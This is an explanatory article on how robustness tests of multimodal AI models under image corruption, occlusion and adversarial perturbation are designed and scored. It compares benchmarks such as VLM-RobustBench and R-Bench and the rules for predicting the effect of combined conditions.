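# Reporting robustness tests of large multimodal models: single conditions and combined noise, occlusion and adversarial stress

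## What robustness tests measure and what it means to combine them

A large multimodal model is an AI model that takes text together with images, and sometimes sound or video, and responds with text or, when it controls a robot, with actions. The most common kind, the vision-language model, handles only images and text. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes how most of these models are built. Engineers take a language model and attach a separately trained image encoder, plus an audio encoder if the model needs to process sound. A small network called a connector then maps the encoder's output into the space in which the language model represents words. Blur in a photograph therefore affects the language model only through the encoder's output.

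*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or working conditions change. It adds that robustness is specific to a condition, so good results under one kind of change do not establish good results under another. A usable claim has to name the system, the behaviour with its pass mark, and the condition. For example, "this classifier keeps at least X% accuracy under Gaussian noise of strength Y" is usable, but "this classifier is robust" leaves out the behaviour and the condition. Here and below, a condition is one specified way of changing the input at one specified strength. The drop is accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy under the condition, in percentage points.

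Most conditions fall under corruption, occlusion or adversarial attack.

A corruption is a change, such as noise, blur or compression, that is not designed to fool a particular model. Low light makes a photograph grainy, a moving camera blurs it, and a messaging app compresses it. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corruptions, which can occur anywhere and do not depend on the model's architecture, from attacks, whose effectiveness depends on what the attacker knows about a specific model.

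Occlusion hides part of the scene, so that evidence is gone and not merely degraded. A grainy picture of a mug still contains the handle. A picture with a cereal box in front of the handle does not, and the model has to infer what it cannot see. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, built a question-answering benchmark of 1,365 images around this ability. For robots, *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) gives occlusion a numerical strength, the hidden share of the target object's area:

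$$S_{\text{occ}} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{visible}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

If 400 of a mug's 1,000 pixels remain in view, the occlusion score is 0.6, the fraction hidden. Occlusion overlaps with corruption. Rain or mud on a lens, for example, both degrades the image and hides parts of it. The main corruption benchmark for image classifiers includes this effect as an extra weather corruption called "spatter".

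In an adversarial attack, someone searches within a stated limit for a change to the input that makes the model fail. A typical limit is that no pixel's brightness may change by more than a few steps. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Accuracy under attack can't be interpreted without a threat model, because an attacker with no limit could replace the picture with another.

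### An average and a minimum

Corruption tests and attack tests both end in a percentage, which makes it tempting to put them in one column and take the mean. The formal definitions show why that goes wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

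Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the data $D$, and $c$ is a corruption drawn from a set $C$ in proportion to how often it occurs in the world. In words: corrupt the images, measure accuracy, and average over the corruptions. For adversarial robustness they give

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change added to the pixels, $\|\delta\|_p$ its size by some chosen measure, and $b$ a small budget. This is accuracy under the most damaging change the budget allows. Read literally, the formula picks a single $\delta$ for all images. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use the stricter form in which the attacker chooses afresh for every image, which can only lower the score.

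Suppose there are ten permitted changes to an image, all equally likely. Model A fails on exactly one of the ten for every image, though not always the same one. Model B withstands all ten on 90% of images and fails all ten on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 90%, but against an attacker who picks the change for each image, A scores 0% and B still scores 90%. The mean of the two measures is 45% for A and 90% for B. The 45% is A's expected accuracy only if an attacker strikes exactly half of all inputs, so using a plain mean assumes that share. If the real share were known, weighting the two scores by it would give a meaningful result, at least for that kind of attacker.

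Adding a mild corruption to the test set raises the average, while adding another permitted attack can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. If the search for successful attacks is weak, the measured minimum will be too high. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model of handwritten digits against several attacks that use the model's gradients to find the most damaging pixel changes. The model appeared to resist these attacks, partly because it had learned to hide its gradients, but its accuracy was only 52% once they included attacks that work without gradients. An average over a fixed list of corruptions does not have this one-sided error.

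Measures in between are legitimate, but they need their own definitions. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) fixes a tolerance $\rho$ and counts an image as failed when more than that share of the permitted changes fools the model. When the tolerance rises from 5% to 20%, model A's score goes from 0% to 100%, while model B's stays at 90%. Because the ranking can reverse in this way, anyone reporting such a score has to choose a tolerance and state it.

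### The ImageNet-C protocol

Current practice in corruption testing goes back to ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced. They applied 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs each labelled with one of 1,000 object classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five preset severity levels, which makes 75 conditions, and each test image has only one corruption at one severity. Researchers are not supposed to train on the corrupted images, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it wasn't trained on.

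Its summary score is the mean corruption error. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the model's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, serves as the yardstick because corruptions differ in difficulty: fog often obscures an object more than a change of brightness does, and without the division the hard corruptions would dominate the mean. ResNet-50, a later network, has a clean error of 23.9% and a mean corruption error of 76.7%. The second figure says that it makes roughly 77 errors for every 100 of AlexNet's, averaged over corruptions. It does not say that the network gets 77% of corrupted images wrong, although readers can easily take it that way. (A companion measure, relative corruption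 error, first subtracts each network's clean error.)

The definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by their frequency in the world, but the mean corruption error weights all 15 equally, so frost counts as much as JPEG compression. The score was also designed for image classifiers. It divides a model's error by that of AlexNet, which can classify images but can't answer questions about them, so a question-answering benchmark needs a different divisor. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow any baseline, and Wang and colleagues leave the baseline in their formula unspecified, but mean corruption errors with different divisors are not on the same scale.

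The layout of corruption families, numbered severities and one change per image did carry over to multimodal models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) takes ImageNet-C as its precedent. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the ImageNet-C scheme to such models and treats attacks as a separate line of work.

Even in ImageNet-C, images were not strictly limited to one change. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as lightly compressed JPEGs and point out that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight compression damage. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) observe that most earlier work tested only single corruptions, although a driver can meet rain on the windscreen, fog and glare together. They trained image classifiers on six corruptions separately and tested them on 160 sequences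 of two to six, including all 30 ordered pairs. Order matters because blurring a noisy image smooths the noise away, while noise added after blurring stays sharp. If a report says only "blur plus noise", readers cannot tell which of these two tests was run.

### Three things called combining

A single-condition test applies one kind of change to each input. "Combining" robustness results can mean averaging the scores from separate tests into one number, as the mean corruption error does, or counting an input as passed only if the model gets it right in every test. Both methods need only single-condition tests. "Combining" can also mean running a combined test in the strict sense, which applies two or more changes to the same input.

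Tramèr and Boneh measured all three on small image classifiers, so their results show how far apart the three are. Their conditions were attacks: pixel noise with a cap on the change to any one pixel, pixel noise with a cap on the total change, and small rotations and shifts. In the mixed attack, the attacker splits the budget between two kinds of change. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

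| Data and attacks | Mean of separate accuracies | Correct under each attack separately | Correct under the mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, per-pixel noise and rotation | 87.6% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel noise and rotation | 72.4% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel noise and total-change noise | 64.1% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

On the digits, more than a fifth of all images are classified correctly under noise alone and under rotation alone but misclassified under a mixture, even though a mixture that uses both applies neither at full strength. The effect in the last row is much smaller. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for a linear classifier, mixing two such kinds of pixel noise gives the attacker no advantage over choosing the better one for each image, while mixing noise with rotation does give an advantage in their statistical model. Their results for neural networks roughly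 match this. How much a combination lowers the score therefore depends on which changes it includes, so no fixed amount can be subtracted from the separate scores to get the combined one.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides the same three readings for multimodal models under ordinary damage. It tests four open-weight vision-language models on 1,500 questions about images, using five kinds of image damage (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and five kinds of damage to the wording of the question (such as typing errors and confused characters), each at four strengths. This gives 40 single conditions and 400 combinations of one image change with one text change, all on the same questions. In one case, the answer stayed "Black" when the image was lightly blurred or a few characters in the question were confused, but changed to "Brown" when both changes were made together.

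Qwen3-VL, the strongest of the four models on clean inputs, averaged 74.28% over the single conditions. It answered only 658 of the 1,500 questions (44%) correctly both on clean inputs and under all 40 single conditions, and it failed 25.84% of those 658 under at least one combination. Its average accuracy over the combinations was 72.96%, only 1.32 points lower than over the single conditions, because it typically fails a vulnerable question under only a few of the 400 combinations. Someone who looked only at the averages would therefore conclude that combining the two kinds of damage has little effect.

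Chance failures do not seem to account for much of the 25.84%, even though a model with 400 chances to fail will fail somewhere. When Wan and Wang reran the recorded failures, about 90% recurred, while only 0.64% of matched passing cases turned into failures. The grading is a bit less reliable, since they reviewed 71 of the study's failures by hand and upheld 57 as valid. The figure also depends on this particular library of changes, and a larger library could only raise it for the same questions.

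Their paper also gives a small example of why the separate scores cannot determine the joint one. In it, a model answers four questions. When only the images are damaged, it gets questions 1 and 2 right. When only the text is damaged, it gets questions 1 and 3 right. When both are damaged, it might get 1 and 3 right, or 2 and 3. Joint accuracy is 50% in either case, but in the second case the model misses question 1, the only question it got right in both separate tests. Joint accuracy could also be lower, since the same separate scores are possible for a model that gets only question 1 right under both kinds of damage, or none.

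### Three rules for predicting a combined result

A combined score is hard to interpret on its own. An accuracy of 61% under noise and occlusion together, for example, could be good or bad depending on the expected accuracy, which has to be predicted from single-condition results using some rule. The difference between the observed and predicted results is the interaction. Ecologists have debated such rules at length because they want to know whether stressors such as warming and a pesticide do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems* traces the three simplest rules to Folt and colleagues, and these rules apply directly to accuracy.

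Suppose a model scores 90% on clean images, 80% under noise and 70% under occlusion. The additive baseline subtracts both drops from the clean score. The multiplicative baseline, or Bliss independence, multiplies the fractions of clean accuracy the model keeps under each condition. The worst-single baseline, which ecologists call dominance, takes the lower of the two single-condition scores.

| Baseline | Calculation | Prediction | An observed 61% is |
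|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90 − 10 − 20 | 60% | 1 point milder than expected |
| Multiplicative | 90 × (80/90) × (70/90) | 62.2% | 1.2 points harsher |
| Worst-single | lower of 80 and 70 | 70% | 9 points harsher |

The same measurement is favourable under the first rule and unfavourable under the other two. Dey and Koops (2021) make this point about ecology in *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*. Studies that agree on the data can still classify the same effect as a harmful synergy or a harmless antagonism, depending on the rule they use.

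Each rule assumes a different overlap between the inputs that fail under each condition. *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors* (Pimentel, Albini and colleagues, 2025) explains this for species, and the same reasoning applies to images. In this example, a model gets 90 of 100 clean images right. It fails on 10 of those 90 when noise is added and on 20 when they are occluded. If no image is in both groups, the model fails on 30 under the combined conditions and gets 60 right, which is the additive figure. If all 10 images lost to noise are also lost to occlusion, it gets 70 right, which is the worst-single figure. If the groups overlap only by chance, about 2 images are in both, and the model gets 62.2 right on average.

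Any result between 60% and 70% is therefore compatible with the model failing under the combined test on exactly those images it had already failed on under noise or occlusion alone. Below 60%, it must have failed on some images that it got right under each condition separately. Above 70%, it must have got at least one image right that it had failed on under a single condition. These bounds assume that images the model gets wrong when clean stay wrong, which is not always true. The observed 61% does not prove that the combination caused new failures, but it does not exclude them either, since new failures and overlapping losses can offset each other. Settling the question requires per-image records of the kind Wan and Wang kept.

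The rules fail in some cases. With single scores of 40% and 35%, the additive baseline predicts an accuracy of −15%. Dey and Koops give a similar example, in which two stressors that kill 55% and 50% of a population separately are predicted to kill 105% together. On a multiple-choice test with four options, predictions become implausible once they fall below about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing alone.

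The multiplicative rule also gives different predictions depending on whether it is applied to accuracy or to error, as Pimentel and colleagues show for survivors and deaths. In the worked example, the error rates are 10% clean, 20% under noise and 30% under occlusion. Noise doubles the error and occlusion triples it, so multiplying the increases predicts an error of 60%, or an accuracy of 40%. The same rule applied to accuracy predicted 62.2%. The observed accuracy of 61% is close to that figure, but against a prediction of 40% the combined effect would look much milder than expected. Since the ImageNet-C tradition reports errors and most question-answering benchmarks report accuracy, the term "multiplicative baseline" is ambiguous unless the paper specifies which measure it used.

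None of the three rules is always correct. The additive rule makes sense if the two conditions cause failures on different inputs, and the worst-single rule makes sense if the same inputs tend to fail under any condition. Researchers who test multimodal models have used more than one rule. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compares damage to several input channels at once with damage to the weakest single channel, and finds that the joint result is mostly no worse. The robot-control benchmark LIBERO-Plus reports an interaction, which it calls a compositionality gap.

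## VLM-RobustBench and its 133 single image conditions

*VLM-RobustBench*, first released in March 2026, tests vision-language models on 49 kinds of image change, one at a time. Of these, 42 come in low, mid and high strengths, and 7 are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down or inverting its colours. That makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 conditions. The benchmark keeps the noise, blur, weather and digital effects from ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions. It adds rotation and warping, shifts in colour and brightness, black patches that hide part of the picture, resizing, and text or watermarks printed over the image.

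The March version covers 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Two are "thinking" versions of Qwen models, which reason at length before they answer. The averages below cover the other nine, which reply with a single letter. A later version for ICML 2026 has 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same headline drops.

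The models answer multiple-choice questions from two existing benchmarks. MMBench questions are mostly about what is visible in the picture, while MMMU-Pro questions are harder and cover subjects such as economics and pharmacy. To save computing time, VLM-RobustBench uses a fifth of each, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, so one percentage point on MMBench is about nine questions. Fixed random seeds ensure that every model gets the same damaged copy of each image. Each model also answers the questions once without an image, and those results are important for interpreting the other scores.

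### Why "high" does not mean "hard"

The largest drops come from changes that move or resample pixels. Enlarging the image sixfold by interpolation ("upsample" at high severity) is the worst condition on MMBench for every model and lowers scores by 26 to 34 points. Elastic warping, which stretches and bends the image, lowers scores by 23 to 29 points at high severity.

More surprising is how much some mild-looking changes cost. Low-severity glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, takes 8.1 points off MMBench accuracy on average. Darkening the image at high severity, to a tenth of its original brightness, takes off 1.6. (For the three Qwen3-VL models alone, an appendix table gives 4.0, still well below their loss under mild glass blur.) Heavy JPEG compression hardly matters. These are the mean drops on MMBench for the two families with the fullest figures:

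| Change | Setting at low, mid, high | Qwen3-VL drop | InternVL3.5 drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsample | 1.5×, 3×, 6× | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | strength 30, 80, 180 | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Glass blur | blur width 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Shot noise | scale 25, 10, 5 (lower is noisier) | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | quality 80, 50, 20 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

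In both families, glass blur does more harm at the low setting than at higher ones. Glass blur both scrambles neighbouring pixels and smooths them, but the benchmark increases only the smoothing from one level to the next. The extra smoothing may reduce the harm by hiding some of the scrambling, as it does with noise. *VLM-RobustBench* offers a hypothesis for the whole pattern. Most of these models cut an image into small square patches and encode each one, so a change that disturbs the structure inside the patches may do more damage than one that darkens them all evenly. The experiments don't test this hypothesis.

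Readers cannot use the severity labels to match one change with another, because the researchers picked each scale separately and the scales have no common unit. In the settings column, "high" means a JPEG quality of 20, an enlargement of 6, or a rotation of 30 degrees. A test that combined "low" JPEG compression with "low" glass blur would mostly measure the effect of the glass blur.

An alternative, matching conditions by the size of the drop, works for only one model at a time. For Qwen3-VL, mild glass blur causes a larger drop than heavy shot noise (7.0 against 5.1 points), but for InternVL3.5 it causes a smaller one (9.8 against 12.4).

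Even within a single kind of change, higher severity does not reliably cause a larger drop in a model's score. VLM-RobustBench counts a violation whenever a lower level causes a larger drop than the next level up. Violations occur in 30.2% of three-level series on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The average rank correlation between severity and drop, which would be 1 if the drop always grew with severity, is 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

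The MMMU-Pro figure probably overstates the problem. About 61% of its results at the three severities are gains or drops of one point or less. When three drops differ only by chance, five of their six possible orders count as violations, so a change with no real effect will usually produce a violation. *VLM-RobustBench* argues that the violations reflect real model behaviour because the images are damaged in the same way on every run. This rules out randomness in the images, but another sample of questions could still reverse a difference of two or three answers. The evidence for glass blur is stronger because its drops are large and both families show the same reversal.

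### When the change alters the right answer

Turning the image upside down, one of the seven on/off changes that look trivial to a person, lowers MMBench scores by 10.3 points. This is more than the average drop for 39 of the 42 high-severity corruptions. Two other on/off changes, inverting the colours and mirroring the image left to right, lower scores by 10.1 and 6.9 points. On MMMU-Pro, the same three changes lower scores by 4.2, 1.4 and 3.6 points.

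Some of this loss comes from the scoring rather than the model. If a question asks which side of the picture the dog is on, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer, but the scoring still uses the original answer key. A model that describes the mirrored image accurately then loses a point. Inverting the colours causes the same problem for questions about colour. It is unclear how many of the 869 questions are affected, and until someone counts them, the flip results are an upper limit on the models' weakness. Resizing the whole image or adding noise does not change the correct answer, so this objection does not apply to the upsampling result unless the damage makes the question impossible to answer.

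### Visual gain and relative corruption error

A drop of four points means one thing if a model needs the picture to answer and another if it can mostly guess from the text. The run without images puts a number on this. Write $A_{\text{clean}}$ for accuracy on clean images, $A_{\varnothing}$ for accuracy with no image and $A_c$ for accuracy under condition $c$. The visual gain and the relative corruption error are then

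$$VG = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\varnothing}, \qquad RCE_c = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_c}{VG}$$

On MMBench, the nine models average 88.2% with clean images. Their mean visual gain is 46.7 points, so they would get about 41.5% right without the images. Turning the images upside down lowers accuracy by 10.3 points. The relative corruption error is this drop as a share of the visual gain, 10.3 / 46.7, or 22%. On MMMU-Pro, the flip lowers accuracy by 4.2 points, but the visual gain is only 11.9 points, so the relative corruption error is 35%.

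Despite the name, this is not ImageNet-C's relative corruption error, which uses AlexNet as its divisor, so the two numbers cannot be compared.

Relative corruption error becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B loses 7.4 points on MMMU-Pro under the strongest upsampling, and its relative corruption error there exceeds 100%. Its visual gain must therefore be below 7.4 points, and it would have scored higher with no image than with the corrupted one.

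### The summary decides the ranking

Averages over 133 conditions hide the worst ones, so *VLM-RobustBench* adds two measures of tail risk. The worst-case drop is the largest of a model's 133 drops. For Molmo2-8B on MMBench, it is 33.9 points, from upsampling. The severe-failure rate is the share of conditions in which the drop passes a relative threshold. InternVL3.5-4B has the highest rate on MMBench, 9.8% (13 of 133 conditions). A separate count uses a fixed threshold of 10 points, which the same model passes in 11 conditions (8.3%).

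Here are all nine models on MMBench, ordered by mean corruption error with Gemma-3-12B as the divisor. "Turned wrong" is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly on the clean image but incorrectly on the damaged one, averaged over conditions.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error | Turned wrong | Worst-case drop | Conditions costing over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
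| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 62.9% | 3.7% | 29.4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 70.8% | 4.5% | 30.2 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 77.5% | 3.7% | 26.3 | 3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 78.2% | 3.2% | 33.9 | 3 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 79.2% | 3.6% | 33.1 | 3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 81.2% | 5.3% | 31.6 | 9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 92.0% | 4.5% | 29.4 | 9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 98.3% | 5.1% | 30.6 | 11 |
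| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 100% | 5.5% | 32.1 | 9 |

Of the nine models, Molmo2-8B has the fewest answers that change from right to wrong and ties for the fewest conditions with drops of over 10 points, but it also has the largest worst-case drop. Its mean relative corruption error is lower than Qwen3-VL-8B's, but its mean corruption error is higher, at 78.2% against 70.8%. The two measures rank the models differently because Qwen3-VL-8B starts from a higher clean accuracy. Its accuracy falls more when the images deteriorate, but stays above Molmo2-8B's.

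The mean corruption error on MMBench mostly reflects clean accuracy. On clean images, Qwen3-VL-8B gets 9.8% of questions wrong and Gemma-3-12B gets 14.7% wrong, a ratio of 67%. Qwen3-VL-8B's mean corruption error across all 133 conditions is 71%. For Molmo2-8B, the clean ratio is 79% and the mean corruption error is 78%. Many of the conditions barely change accuracy, so each of them contributes roughly the clean ratio to the mean.

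The two metrics disagree more sharply on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B has a mean relative corruption error of −6.8% there, so it is the only model that scores higher on average on damaged images than on clean ones. By mean corruption error it ranks sixth of nine at 98.9%, barely better than Molmo2-8B, which serves as the divisor and has the lowest clean accuracy. A buyer who looked only at mean relative corruption error would choose Qwen3-VL-4B, even though it answers just 31.5% of the clean questions correctly.

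*VLM-RobustBench* attributes the negative score to the model's small reliance on images, though chance may also contribute. The model scores above its clean result in 74% of the 133 conditions, but all of the comparisons use the same clean run. If that run scored slightly low by chance, the model would look slightly more robust than it is in every condition, and averaging over more conditions would not correct the error.

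Robustness also depends on how a model answers. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-4B gets 43.5% on clean MMMU-Pro questions and loses 2.5 points on average. In its worst condition it loses 19.1 points, compared with 7.4 for the version that answers directly. The thinking version probably gains more accuracy from the image, so it can lose more when the image is degraded.

These summaries are all valid but suit different purposes, so calling a model "the most robust" is meaningful only if the summary is named. Someone choosing a model for blurry or badly resized photographs needs to know how often it will be right. Accuracy under those conditions shows this directly, and mean corruption error shows it roughly. Relative corruption error is more useful for studying how a model handles images, provided the visual gain, which is its denominator, is large enough.

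### Other lists, other scores

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MLLM-IC, which tests 34 capabilities, from recognising an object to logical reasoning, under 40 corruption types at five severity levels. If a corruption setting has a natural range, the researchers divide it into five. Otherwise, they set the top level at the strongest damage that still leaves the image recognisable to a person. This ties some of the severity labels to human perception, but mild glass blur shows that recognisability to people is a poor guide to model accuracy.

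On a reduced version of the test, Qiu and colleagues found that 11 models averaged 65.0% on clean images and 60.1% on corrupted ones. Blur lowered the average most, to 55.1%, followed by compression, at 56.2%. Geometric changes lowered it least, to 63.9%. In *VLM-RobustBench*, by contrast, JPEG compression seems almost harmless and geometric distortion seems to be among the most damaging corruptions.

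Much of this contradiction arises because the two benchmarks group corruptions differently. In MLLM-IC, a geometric change applies one transformation to the whole image, while local distortions belong to a separate "shape-changing" group, which scored 59.3%. VLM-RobustBench includes elastic warping in its geometric group, where it causes most of that group's accuracy loss. The compression gap is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier relative of the Qwen3-VL models, lost 13 points under MLLM-IC's compression group, falling from 78.7% to 65.7%, whereas Qwen3-VL lost 0.3 points under VLM-RobustBench's strongest JPEG setting. The label "compression" alone is not enough to tell whether MLLM-IC's settings are harsher, its group contains more than JPEG, or the newer models are more robust to compression.

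Studies can also differ in how they measure change. Qiu and colleagues calculate sensitivity as the percentage fall from severity level 1 to level 5, without comparing either to clean images. If level 1 already causes most of the drop in performance, as with glass blur, a model can look insensitive to a corruption that greatly reduces its performance.

Some older work scored image descriptions instead of checking for correct answers. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMCBench, whose image section uses 29 corruptions at a light and a heavy intensity. The models describe each corrupted image, and a separate model, CLIP, measures how similar the description is to the original image. MMCBench multiplies each similarity by 100 and adds the results over the 29 corruptions, so the maximum score is 2,900. The best model,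 CogVLM, averaged 857, which is about 30% of the maximum but can't be converted into accuracy.

A model can have a low total because corruption made its captions worse, because its captions are poor even for clean images, or because it doesn't caption damaged images. MiniGPT-v2 came last partly for the third reason, though in some applications declining to describe an unreadable picture is the right behaviour.

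MMCBench also shows how image selection affects a ranking. Zhang and colleagues used a random set of 1,000 images and a "hard" set of images whose captions from three older models had changed most under corruption. On random images with light damage, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 844 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5 scored 820. On hard images with heavy damage, the order reversed, with Qwen-VL-Chat at 631 and LLaVA-v1.5 at 728.

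### What 133 results leave open about any pair

Each of these tests applies one listed change per image. Qwen3-VL-8B has a clean accuracy of 90.2% on MMBench. Mild glass blur lowers this by 8.2 points, and the strongest elastic warping lowers it by 27.0. For images with both changes, the additive baseline predicts 55.0%, the multiplicative baseline 57.5% and the worst-single baseline 63.2%. The published scores provide no basis for choosing among these predictions.

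Per-question records would narrow this down, and the flip rates show that the researchers scored every question under every condition. But those records couldn't show failures that occur only when conditions are combined, because the researchers didn't test any model on such images.

Two changes together may also be less harmful than one. The benchmark's low setting for darkening multiplies brightness by 0.7, and its low setting for brightening multiplies it by 1.3. Applied one after the other, they leave the image at 0.91 of its original brightness, which is closer to the original than either change alone would leave it.

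The order of corruptions can matter even more than the choice of corruptions. *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested the vision-language model LLaVA on a ten-class version of ImageNet, with two corruptions applied to each image. Accuracy was 49.5% for the pair labelled noise plus blur and 25.1% for blur plus noise. The labels appear to give the order in which the corruptions were applied. If so, reversing the order changed accuracy by 24 points, which fits the order effect that Mason and colleagues described for image classifiers. No formula based only on one noise score and one blur score could predict both results. With 133 conditions, there are more than 8,000 pairs of different conditions, before counting order.

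## R-Bench, BENCH-C and the case for changing one thing at a time

VLM-RobustBench does not test pairs of changes. Whether that is a gap or a sensible restriction depends on the purpose of the test, and two other benchmarks take opposite approaches. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed *R-Bench* to model everything that can happen to a picture between the scene and the model. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, introduced BENCH-C, which applies one corruption at a time so that testers can trace a failure to its cause.

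### Seven steps from the scene to the model

R-Bench divides the picture's route into seven steps and lists 33 kinds of damage along it:

| Step | Examples of damage |
|---|---|
| Environment | glare, darkness, an obstacle in front of the object |
| Camera | fogged lens, dirt on the lens, shaking |
| Conversion to digital | white noise, impulse noise |
| Encoding | JPEG compression, reduced colours |
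| Transmission | lost, repeated or swapped image blocks |
| Decoding | wrong saturation or brightness |
| Post-processing | traces of noise removal, over-sharpening |

Software can produce the damage in the last five steps. To capture glare, darkness, obstacles and shaking, the researchers drove a small robot with a camera through rooms, streets and garages. They took a clean picture, introduced the damage, and photographed the same scene again. The second picture had to match the first "except for the target distortion".

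That requirement also shows that the seven steps never add up. Li and colleagues file each damaged image under one kind of damage and describe none that passes through several steps. A phone picture taken at dusk may be dark, noisy, compressed and then sharpened, and R-Bench has no condition for it. (Its real photographs may be less pure than their labels. A picture taken in the dark usually has sensor noise as well.)

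The omission matters most for post-processing, which damages an image as a side effect of repairing earlier damage. For example, a filter that removes grain also softens the picture. Running it on a clean image measures only the softening, so a filter that looks harmful in R-Bench could still help with grainy photographs.

R-Bench has 1,485 questions, split equally among multiple choice, short answers and captions. Each question comes with one clean image and one damaged image, which leaves an average of 45 questions for each kind of damage and 15 for each kind at each strength. VLM-RobustBench uses the same questions in all 133 conditions, but R-Bench tests different kinds of damage on different questions, so a gap between its JPEG and dirty-lens scores may come partly from the questions.

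This weakens one of its main findings, that models score lowest on damage from the environment and the camera. Li and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains plenty of compressed images but few with these kinds of damage. That is plausible, but the robot photographs also came with newly written questions, and harder questions could produce the same scores. Nor can anyone check whether models fail the same questions under noise and blur, since no question appears under both.

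### Absolute and relative robustness

Let $x$ be the clean image, $x'$ the damaged one, $f$ the model's answer and $y$ the correct answer. A scoring function compares two answers and returns a number from 0 to 1. R-Bench then defines

$$R_a = \text{Score}(y, f(x')), \qquad R_r = \text{Score}(y, f(x))\cdot \text{Score}(f(x), f(x'))$$

Absolute robustness, $R_a$, is performance on damaged images. Relative robustness, $R_r$, is meant to capture stability. Its formula multiplies the similarity between a model's answers on the clean and damaged images by its score on the clean image, because similarity alone would give a Model that repeats the same mistake a perfect score.

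For multiple choice, every score is 0 or 1, and $R_r$ becomes the share of questions answered correctly both times. Despite its name, relative robustness therefore still depends on clean accuracy. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 clean questions right and 72 of those right under damage, while model B gets 60 right and the same 60 right under damage. Relative robustness is 72% for A and 60% for B, even though A lost 18 correct answers and B lost none.

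BENCH-C's 2026 revision also reports "relative robustness", but its figures are corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. On that measure A gets 80% and B gets 100%, so the order reverses. A reader who finds "relative robustness" in two papers has to check which formula each one used.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest on both of R-Bench's measures. On mildly damaged multiple-choice images, its absolute score was 81.8% and its relative score was 74.7%. The 7-point difference comes from questions it got right on the damaged image but wrong on the clean one. Some of these correct answers were probably luck, since the researchers could not control the randomness setting of every model they tested. Captions of the same clean photograph can also vary in wording, and R-Bench does not report how much, so it is hard to attribute a low relative score for captions to damage alone.

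### Severity levels based on human perception

R-Bench defines its three strengths by their effect on people. At "low", people can tell the damaged picture from the original. At "mid", the content looks noticeably different but people still understand it. At "high", the damage is bad enough to mislead them, for instance about how many people are in the picture. In principle, "high" therefore means the same for glare as for compression, unlike in VLM-RobustBench, which sets its scales separately.

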